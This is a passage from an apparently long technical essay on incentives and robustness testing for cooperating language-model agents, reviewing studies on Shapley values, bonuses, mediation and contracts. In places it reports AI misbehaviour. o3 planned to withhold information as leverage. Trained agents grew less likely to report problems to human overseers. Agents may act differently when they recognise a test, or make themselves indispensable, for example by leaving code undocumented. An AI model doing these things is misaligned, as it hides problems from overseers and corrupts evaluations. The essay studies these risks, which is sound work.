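where |C| is the number of agents in the group. When all five agents are necessary, whoever joins last adds 50 and the others add nothing. Each agent comes last in a fifth of the orders, so its value is 10.

| How the work combines when all five help | Output | Each marginal contribution | Total of the five | Each Shapley value |
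|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every fix adds 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Nothing works without all five | 50 | 50 | 250 | 10 |
| Five copies of one fix | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Shapley values match an equal split here because the agents are interchangeable. Suppose instead that one agent builds a tool, and two others can each produce 15 units with it and nothing without it. The marginal contributions are 30 for the toolmaker and 15 for each user, which add up to 60, twice the output of 30. The toolmaker's Shapley value is 15 and each user's is 7.5.

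Calculating these values takes far more information than splitting the bonus equally. The developer has to know or estimate the output of every possible group, which means 32 groups for five agents and about a million for twenty. Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the work. But when the agents run on language models, the same group can produce different output on two runs, and the developer may mistake that difference for an agent's contribution.

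Splitting the output by Shapley value can also leave an agent with a loss. Suppose one of the five necessary agents spends 12 units on its part and the others spend 3 each. The project is worth doing, since it produces 50 units at a total cost of 24, but the first agent's Shapley value of 10 doesn't cover its costs. The developer can instead reimburse each agent's costs and split the remaining 26 units equally, which leaves each agent 5.2 ahead but gives agents a reason to exaggerate their costs.

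Marginal-contribution rewards also encourage agents to make themselves indispensable. If the five agents redesign their separate fixes so that none works without the others, their total pay rises from 50 to 250 although the output stays the same. A single agent could also make itself indispensable by leaving its code undocumented so that nobody else can run it.

### The lazy agent

Reinforcement learning researchers found a related problem long before language-model agents. In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents that all received the team's reward. Sometimes one agent did the work while its partner did almost nothing, which they called the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent had learned something useful, its partner's clumsy early attempts got in its way and lowered the reward, so the partner learned not to try.

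Unlike in ordinary free-riding, each agent would have gained by learning to help, because it received the full team reward rather than a fraction of it. But it had trouble working out which of its actions raised the reward. If the same method trained the five agents on their total output, and each of the other four helped at random half the time, their contributions would make the reward vary by about 10 units from round to round, as much as a fix adds. In a group of 100, the other 99 would make it vary by about 50, and an agent would need many more rounds to learn the effect of its own work.

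Sunehag and colleagues trained a network that split the estimated value of the team's actions into one part per agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer had earlier proposed rewards based on the difference each agent makes to the team's result, which remove most of the variation caused by other agents. A developer who trains agents on a shared bonus can get a lazy agent even if the bonus is large. A frozen language model doesn't learn from rewards in this way, so its idleness needs another explanation.

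### Everyone Contributes!

Experiments with language models use the word "reward" for very different things. Some train on it, while others only mention it in a prompt. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, used rewards for training. Three small models answered a question in turn, and the last answer counted as the group's. Each model saw either the answer just before its own or all the earlier ones. The reward for agent i was

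−(cost of its answer) + γ × cᵢ²/B + (ρ/n) × C − P if C is below B

where cᵢ is the quality of the agent's own answer, C is the quality of the final answer, B is the quality that counts as success and n is the number of agents. The second term pays the agent for its own work, the third pays it an equal share of a group reward, and the fourth fines everyone if the group fails.

Liang and colleagues state a theorem that these rewards have exactly one equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds. This result depends heavily on its conditions. Each agent's share of the group reward, ρ/n, must exceed the highest cost of improving an answer by one unit. In the public goods game, this raises the marginal return above 1, so the dilemma disappears. It is the same remedy as paying a pool of 15 for a fix worth 10, and someone outside the group has to fund it. The theorem also assumes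 that every agent contributes at least a little, on the grounds that language models normally write something when prompted.

The proof also uses a different reward from the one the paper defines. Its bonus depends on the previous agent's quality as well as the agent's own, and it treats the group's result as the sum of all the contributions. The proof concludes that every agent contributes fully, but in a numerical example that allowed contributions from 0 to 1, the first agent gave only 0.267 while the last two gave 1.

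The experiments used the rewards to train a small controller for each agent, which chose settings such as the maximum length and randomness of the agent's answers. The language models' own weights did not change. The table shows scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when each model received only the previous answer.

| Version | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
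|---|---|---|
| One Qwen3-8B, shown worked examples | 67 | 92 |
| Three different models, without the scheme | 72 | 79 |
| Three different models, with the scheme | 78 | 93 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B, without the scheme | 71 | 77 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B, with the scheme | 78 | 94 |

The scheme clearly improved the groups' scores, but on mathematics most of the gain only brought the group level with a single model. Without the scheme, three copies of Qwen3-8B scored 15 points below one copy that worked alone with examples. With it, they scored 2 points above. The MMLU test had only 100 questions, so a gain of 6 points there is six questions. The order in which the models answered mattered more than the scheme. When the smallest of the three models answered last, the group scored between 44% and 56% on MMLU, compared with 69% to 78% in every other order.

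Liang and colleagues didn't test the parts of the reward separately, so the shared part may have contributed little. The frozen models also had no chance to decide that helping wasn't worth it. The experiment supports training on a mixture of individual and group rewards, but provides little evidence about whether a bonus would persuade an unwilling agent to help.

### Shapley-Coop

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents negotiate how to split what the group earned. In the simplest test, one of two agents in a room had to pull a lever, losing 1 point, so that the other could leave through a door and gain 10. Together they gain 9 points, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5, and the agent that leaves should give the other 5.5.

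Before acting, each agent considered whether its plan would help or harm the other, and offered or asked for compensation. After acting, the agents estimated their contributions and negotiated again. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 failed when they couldn't negotiate, and only sometimes cooperated when they negotiated without these steps. The steps before acting were enough for them to cooperate, but one agent often got a much better deal than the other. Adding the second negotiation brought the payments close to 4.5 each.

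In a longer game, four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attention earned only 0.5, though the team needed both to win. Winning also earned a group reward, which was larger if more heroes survived and the fight was short. The published figures cover nine games per method. The heroes drew the monster's attention about 12 times in total with ordinary negotiation and about 62 times with the full method. Their combined damage matched or exceeded the monster's health in eight of the nine games with the full method and in none with ordinary negotiation.

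The agreed shares of the group reward were also fairly accurate. With the full method, every hero's average share was within 3 percentage points of the expected share, while errors reached 6 points when the heroes didn't estimate their contributions. However, the formula printed for those estimates averages the same marginal contribution repeatedly, so it gives the marginal contribution rather than the Shapley value. When several agents are all necessary, each could use the formula to claim the whole reward, and the negotiation would have to reduce their claims.

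In a simulated software company, for example, the programmer argued, "Without me, no app exists". This was true, but it was equally true of some of the other agents. For a painting program, the agents agreed to give 35% of the bonus to the programmer, 25% to the code reviewer and 20% to the product officer. For a body-mass calculator, the technology officer got 25%, although its contribution was between 5% and 12% by a measure based on code, decisions, documents and fixed bugs. The programmer also got 25%, although its contribution was at least 31% by the same measure.

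The points in the two games belonged to individual agents and could pass from one agent to another. The percentages in the software company were only notional, and the agents agreed on them after finishing the work. The software company therefore tests whether agents can divide credit sensibly, but not whether the prospect of a reward makes them work harder.

### A bonus for sharing information

The experiment by Yadav and colleagues, in which some agents withheld information that cost nothing to send, comes closer to testing a bonus. The prompt set the group's revenue as the goal, but the bonus went to individual agents. An agent earned $1,000 for each piece of information it truthfully sent, in addition to $10,000 per finished task. The bonus did not reduce other agents' revenue. Yadav and colleagues also tried explicitly instructing agents to request, send and submit promptly and, separately,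 hiding the other agents' revenues.

| Model | Tasks finished, original version | With the bonus | With explicit instructions | With revenues hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 100 | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 137 | 157 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 137 | 166 | 118 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 123 | 129 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 14 | 19 | 25 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 68 | 75 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 126 | 140 | 112 |
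| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 163 | 165 | 162 |

The bonus nearly tripled the output of o3. Its recorded reasoning suggests that o3 already thought of information as something to trade, which gave it a clear reason to send information once sending earned money. In 39% of its entries, o3 explicitly planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". No entries from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 contained such plans.

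For the other seven models, explicit instructions worked at least as well as the bonus, and for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 they worked considerably better. The instructions also cost nothing. Each task needs four pieces of information, so bonuses could add $4,000 to the cost of a $10,000 task, and more if agents send pieces that nobody uses. Gemini-2.5-Pro sent noticeably more unrequested information when the bonus was available but finished almost the same number of tasks. The system ignored duplicates, so agents could not earn money by sending the same piece repeatedly.

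Hiding the revenues helped several models, perhaps because they had been trying to beat one another. This version also removed system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier reasoning, which could also explain the improvement. A developer who pays individual bonuses should still consider keeping the balances private, but it is worth testing both versions because Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat worse without the information.

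### Rivalry between groups

If agents compete with whoever they can see, a developer might have them compete against another group. Suppose two groups of five work on separate copies of the project, and the group with the higher output wins a prize of 10 units, or 2 per member. A random draw decides ties. When all ten agents help, each group has a 50% chance of winning. An agent that doesn't help makes its group lose, so it gives up an average of 1 unit of prize money, the same amount it saves by not helping. A prize slightly above 10 therefore makes helping worthwhile in both groups, while a bonus for everyone would cost more than 50.

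A small prize is enough to motivate members because a single missing fix decides which group wins. But if one group has already fallen behind, its members have no reason to catch up, and the leading group can relax too. A group can also win by damaging its rival or refusing to share a repaired tool, so the smaller prize may not save money overall if the groups depend on each other.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested team rivalry without a prize. Six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three sets of rules. In the first, every agent played all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other, and each agent tried to get the highest team score. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals and pursued both goals. The program declared a winning team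 but gave it nothing, so the group reward existed only as a goal in the prompt.

Agents running on Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning cooperated most in the combined version, both overall and in the first round with a new partner. Agents running on Cogito 14B were the exception, cooperating more in general and especially when they played only against the rival team. Tonini and Galke suspect they understood the game less well.

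Rivalry between the teams may not be the main cause of the cooperation. In the combined version, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, whose team earned 6 points per round if both cooperated, 5 if one defected and 2 if both did. Agents trying to raise their team's score would therefore have a reason to cooperate in those matches even if no other team existed. The first-round result is harder to explain this way because the prompt hid the opponent's identity, though each agent still had a 40% chance of facing a teammate. A version with the same teams and team goal but no declared winner would separate the two explanations.

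### Choosing and checking a bonus

These experiments don't show that a shared bonus works better than paying the same amount to the agents that helped. The clearest effect of payment was on o3, and it came from an individual bonus. If the developer can easily identify useful work, paying for it directly is the safer choice. A shared bonus is more attractive when the agents' contributions are hard to separate, and it needs little or no extra money when the project requires every agent.

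A developer can tell which case applies by removing one agent's work at a time and measuring how much output falls. If the five losses add up to roughly the total output, the contributions are separable and the developer can reward each one individually. If they add up to much more, the agents depend on one another, and an equal split may be enough once they trust each other to help. If they add up to much less, the agents are probably duplicating work, and a larger bonus would mostly reward more duplication.

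If the sum of the losses rises after the bonus starts but output does not, that suggests agents are making themselves harder to replace. If the bonus depends on reaching a target, the developer should also check what agents do once the group can no longer reach it. If they stop working until the next round, smaller and more frequent targets would waste less of their time, although each one needs its own bonus.

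## Testing whether cooperation lasts

The developer of the five-agent project may have set up loans, donations, a shared bonus and a payment of 2 coins per fix. If the agents cooperate, these incentives may not be the reason, and the cooperation may end when conditions change. The developer can check both possibilities with a series of tests that starts with the economy as designed and makes conditions harder step by step.

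### The measure and the comparison runs

The developer first decides what counts as cooperation, for example that the agents take at least 75% of their chances to help. Applying that level to single rounds would be too strict. In a group of five where each agent helps 80% of the time at random, three or fewer will help in about a quarter of rounds, a rate of 60% or less. Over a block of 50 rounds, the group falls below 75% only about 3% of the time. A run of 200 rounds contains four such blocks, so about one run in ten would still fail by chance. The level should therefore be well below the rate at which the agents usually help.

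Average cooperation can also stay high while a collapse is beginning. *SODE* (2026), which studies a society of five agents, records the round in which each agent first defects against each of the others. If that round comes earlier from one game to the next, the agents are learning to defect before the end. In a 100-round game where nobody cooperates after the first defection, moving that defection from round 100 to round 90 lowers average cooperation only from 99% to 89%.

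The developer should also decide beforehand on the rules for discarding runs. Regmi and colleagues excluded 7 of their 98 runs of the simulated Nepali town. One had 56 tourist arrivals, below the minimum of 56.5 set in advance. The other six stopped because a language model kept producing faulty tool calls. If such crashes could also happen in use, the developer should count them as failures.

The next step is to run the agents without the economy. Removing it also removes the text about coins from the prompt, which may itself change behaviour, so it helps to add a second version in which the program records coins that buy nothing. Both versions need the same computing budget as the original. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), groups of up to nine agents trained on one shared reward outscored a single agent, but the single agent made up about four fifths of the difference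 when it could write as many tokens as the group.

The developer then removes one incentive at a time, as Hansen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues did with the features of their economies. The results can mislead when incentives affect the same decision. In the example, a helper is 1 unit short. If the payment and the bonus each add 1.5 units, either one is enough, so removing one changes nothing and both seem to have no effect. If each adds only 0.6, removing either one stops the helping, so each seems solely responsible for it. Adding each incentive alone to the version without an economy distinguishes these cases. With four incentives, that makes ten versions in total.

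### Hiding the end date

Some agents cooperate only while they expect more rounds. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, stopped cooperating in the last round when it knew that round was the last. The developer should test agents both with and without telling them the number of rounds.

Teo's open-ended prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one. Such games average only 5 rounds, too few to show whether cooperation lasts. At 99%, games average 100 rounds, and about one in seven reaches round 200. The developer can instead say nothing about when the game ends, but then the agents have to guess how likely another round is.

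Interpreting the results depends on exactly what the prompt told agents about when the game would end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version, which described games of random length with an upper limit that players knew. Every game actually had 15 rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number but no information about the end. Cooperation averaged between 89% and 95% through round 15. That would contradict backward induction only if the agents had known which round was the last.

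Long runs also give agents more history to read. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer recall to less cooperation in repeated games where future payoffs lose only 1% of their value per round. In one of them, a three-player public goods game with a marginal return of 0.5, full contribution can be sustained with a discount factor of only 0.5, well below the game's 0.99, so discounting can't explain the decline. In Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, however, a longer record of past gifts helped cooperation. Since the direction of the effect isn't settled, the agents in the test should have the same amount of memory as they will in use.

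### Free-riders, group size and the mix of models

Next, the developer replaces one agent, then two, then three, with scripts that never help. The measure should now cover only the remaining agents, because with two scripts in a group of five, the whole group's rate of helping can't exceed 60% even if every other agent always helps.

If all the remaining agents keep helping, each gets 5 units per round with one free-rider, 3 with two and 1 with three, not counting coins. They are therefore still better off than if nobody helped. If they stop helping after the first free-rider appears, the developer can remove the script and see whether they start again.

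A test of group size needs two versions, one in which each fix is always worth 10 units in total and one in which it is always worth 2 units to each agent. With only the first version, each agent's return from a fix would fall as the group grew, so the test couldn't separate the effect of group size from the effect of that lower return.

Three models can fill five places in 21 ways, and six can fill them in 252. Starting from the mix the developer plans to use and replacing one agent's model at a time is more practical than testing every mix. Models differed so widely in Affonso's tests that a routine change of model can have the same effect as adding a free-rider.

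### A sudden loss of income

For the last test, the program removes half of every agent's coins at round 101 and leaves the payment per fix unchanged. Cutting the payment from 2 coins to 0.5 would instead test how agents respond to price, because a helper would lose 0.5 coins on every fix and could sensibly stop helping.

Recovery time is the number of rounds after the loss until the group's average over the last ten rounds returns to 75% and stays there. To separate the effect of the loss from changes that would have happened anyway, the developer can save the system's state at round 100 and continue from it twice, once with the loss and once without. In the ten-agent scrip system, halving the supply of 20 coins makes more requests fail even when every agent chooses its best strategy, so the developer should either return the missing coins after a set time or expect the average to recover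 to a level below 75%.

Hansen and colleagues' scarcity version halved the number of jobs from the first round onward, so it shows how agents behave when jobs are scarce throughout, but not how they recover from a loss.

### How many runs are enough

If an economy fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with n clean runs, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

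p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Experiments in this research often have only five runs, which leaves their success rates uncertain. Three of the small models in the Energy Society stayed active through all five competitive runs, and Claude Sonnet 5's banks survived all five FRAIL episodes with coalitions. Either result could come from a system that fails 45% of the time. Cooperation developed in three of Vallinder and Hughes's five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is compatible with a true rate from 15% to 95%.

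Comparing versions with and without payments is harder still. If all five runs with payments succeed, at least four of the five runs without payments must fail for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test). Using the same random seeds for both versions helps, but even if payments made no difference, the same version would do better in all five pairs one time in 16. Regmi and colleagues had nine matched pairs, for which that chance is one in 256.

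Adding rounds or agents doesn't solve this, because agents in the same run react to each other. A 200-round run with 18 agents produces thousands of decisions, but they all come from one run.

Testing ten versions 59 times each would take 590 runs. The developer can instead start by running each version five times. This gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one failure if a version fails half the time, but only a 41% chance if it fails 10% of the time. The developer can then run the chosen design 59 times under the harshest conditions it has to survive. If any of those runs fails, the test hasn't shown that the failure rate is below 5%. A test that allows one failure takes 93 runs to show this, and the developer has to choose that plan at the start.

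### Mediation and contracts as alternatives to money

An economy that passes these tests may still work less well than a simpler way of getting agents to cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared four ways of getting agents to cooperate when each was instructed to maximise its own points. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. They ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was tested with and without reasoning.

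Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and agents saw what their new partner had done recently. A longer version of the record also included the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and they played under the winning one.

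A mediator is a program that acts for any agent that hands over its decision. In the running example, it could make all five agents help if all five delegate, and make none of its agents help otherwise. An agent that delegates when the other four do gets 7 units instead of 0, and it never loses by delegating. But if one agent refuses, the mediator makes none of the others help. A mediator with a lower threshold could make its agents help when at least four delegate. If only four delegated, they would get 5 units each. But if all five delegated, any one of them could leave and get 8 units instead of 7.

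A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the agents. For example, an agent that doesn't help could owe 2 units, split among the other four. Not helping saves it only 1 unit, so it does better by helping, whatever the others do.

Scores in the table run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

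| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory predicts that all the mechanisms except the shorter reputation record can support full cooperation in the same strong sense, so the gaps in results reflect how well the models used them. Reputation did badly partly because agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Zhu and colleagues got much better results when recipients described donors in public messages. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that agents given only a history lacked a shared rule for judging it. He also warns that the ranking applies to these designs,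 not to reputation or contracts in general.

Selection helped cooperation here because the models that used the mechanisms well also earned more. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly. The six models never changed their behaviour during the simulation, so the near-perfect scores show which models would spread but don't measure what a model would learn. Tewolde and colleagues recorded over 50,000 decisions but ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any particular group.

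### A market with 18 agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested more mechanisms in a richer setting. Its 18 agents all ran on DeepSeek-V3, and each could make one of three goods. Making it lowered the agent's utility (the study's measure of payoff) by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. Agents had to barter with their neighbours, and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. Ng and Shen prompted the agents to care only about their own utility.

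Ng and Shen ran eight conditions for 200 rounds each. Agents that always cheated joined in rounds 51, 101 and 151, until they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table gives the honest agents' average utility, added up over the rounds.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
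| A regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation scored highest, 29% above communication alone. Most of the ranking was already in place in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived, so poor protection against cheats can't be the only reason punishment and complaints scored low. The communication-only market also held up fairly well, perhaps because agents in every condition traded repeatedly and could see how each partner had behaved. In that respect, the communication-only market is closer to repetition in *CoopEval* than to having no mechanism.

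Contracts ranked first in *CoopEval*, but in the market they did worse than communication alone, with 2,717 completed trades compared with 12,563. The *CoopEval* agents voted on one contract that covered the whole game, while the market agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each delivery. The market agents created 4,817 contracts, of which 723 were refused and 725 expired unanswered. They then broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty of 6 units. A developer who wants contracts should probably write one standing agreement for the whole project.

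Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with language-model agents instructed to disrupt it, and tried six versions of those instructions. The most damaging version lowered honest agents' utility by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. Utility stayed positive in every round and recovered within about 10 to 20 rounds after each group of newcomers arrived.

The 13.3% is a rough figure. One version of the instructions raised honest agents' utility by 14%, and with one run per version, ordinary variation could account for much of either change. Ng and Shen call a mechanism robust if it yields higher utility than a market without it under the same attack, but they report the strongest disruption only for the mediated market. The newcomers also enlarged the market each time they joined, so a run with honest newcomers would show how much of the recovery came from having more agents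 to trade with.

The market had no sudden loss of income either. Ng and Shen cite research by Chacon-Chamorro and others in which language-model agents coped better with disruptive newcomers than reinforcement-learning agents did, but worse with losses of resources. So a group that passes the free-rider test could still fail the income test.

### Neither comparison included money

Neither study tested a currency, a loan or an added group reward. Contracts in *CoopEval* moved points between players according to their actions, but an agent couldn't save those points and buy help with them later. Tewolde and colleagues also excluded any mechanism that adds points from outside, which rules out a bonus from the developer. The public goods game divides a pool among its players, but it did so in every condition, including the one without a mechanism.

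Ng and Shen's market used barter throughout. Agents could spend utility to punish others or file a complaint, and some rules fined them utility, but they couldn't buy goods with it. The studies therefore can't show that mediation or contracts work better than money.

Krishnan and Imas tested a currency in a market where free-riding was impossible, while Ng and Shen's market allowed cheating but had no currency. Adding coins to Ng and Shen's market as a ninth condition would fill this gap, but it would need two versions. In the first, the software would exchange coins and goods at the same moment, so neither side could cheat and the software would act as a mediator. In the second, a seller could keep the coins and deliver nothing. Only the second would show what the currency adds by itself.

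### From games to real work

All these tests assume that agents which cooperate in a game will also work well together. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) checked this in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, using 41 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games, including a public goods game. Copies of it then formed four small teams that used a shared budget of $0.50 to $10 to analyse a dataset and write a scientific report. Another language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

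Behaviour in the games predicted the results, but not always in the expected direction. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the listed behaviour, after adjusting for model size and general ability.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving more to the group's public good | −5 | +15 | −27 |
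| More effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's payoff | +2 | −4 | −10 |
| Taking more from a shared pool to improve one's own part of a joint product | −2 | −16 | −23 |

Models that took less from the shared pool wrote reports that did better on all three scores, which makes sense for teams that also shared a budget. No other behaviour was related to all three scores in the same direction. On these figures, a developer who chose the most generous model in the public goods game would have got less accurate and less complete reports.

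The estimates are probably less certain than they look. Kumar and colleagues analysed 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model has only one set of game scores, so there are just 41 sets to compare. The published equation uses eleven characteristics of each model and has no separate term for other differences between models. Kumar and colleagues present the results as associations, not as evidence that cooperativeness causes better reports. One pass through all six games took about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single scientific task, so the games can still serve as an early screen if the developer checks the chosen models on real work.

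When Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1's groups on the shared reward, the groups' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, but their cooperation in collective-action experiments didn't improve consistently. Agents also became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three scenarios, although they still refused almost all harmful actions. Tests of cooperation should therefore also record how the group treats people outside it.

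### When agents recognise a test

Agents may behave differently if they realise they are in a simulation. Suppose they recognise the test in 40% of runs and always help in those, but help only half the time otherwise. The test would show 70% cooperation, while the real project would get 50%. Neither *CoopEval* nor the marketplace study has a version that would detect this difference.

A similar error can occur when agents recognise the game. The models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this was because the game is simple or appears often in training text. Teo's models also seemed to respond to the type of game. A developer can check for this by describing the same payoffs in two ways, as a game with points and as ordinary project work with real files and deadlines. If the agents help much more in one version, the developer should rely on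 the results from the version closer to actual use.

Recorded work makes an even better test. When Regmi and colleagues tested how reliably a model called its tools, a simplified test with three tools showed 100% success but missed a fault that occurred in the full simulation. They concluded that such tests should replay real requests. A developer could replay tasks from old projects, giving each agent its usual tools, messages and memory, and then keep measuring the agents the same way once the real project starts.
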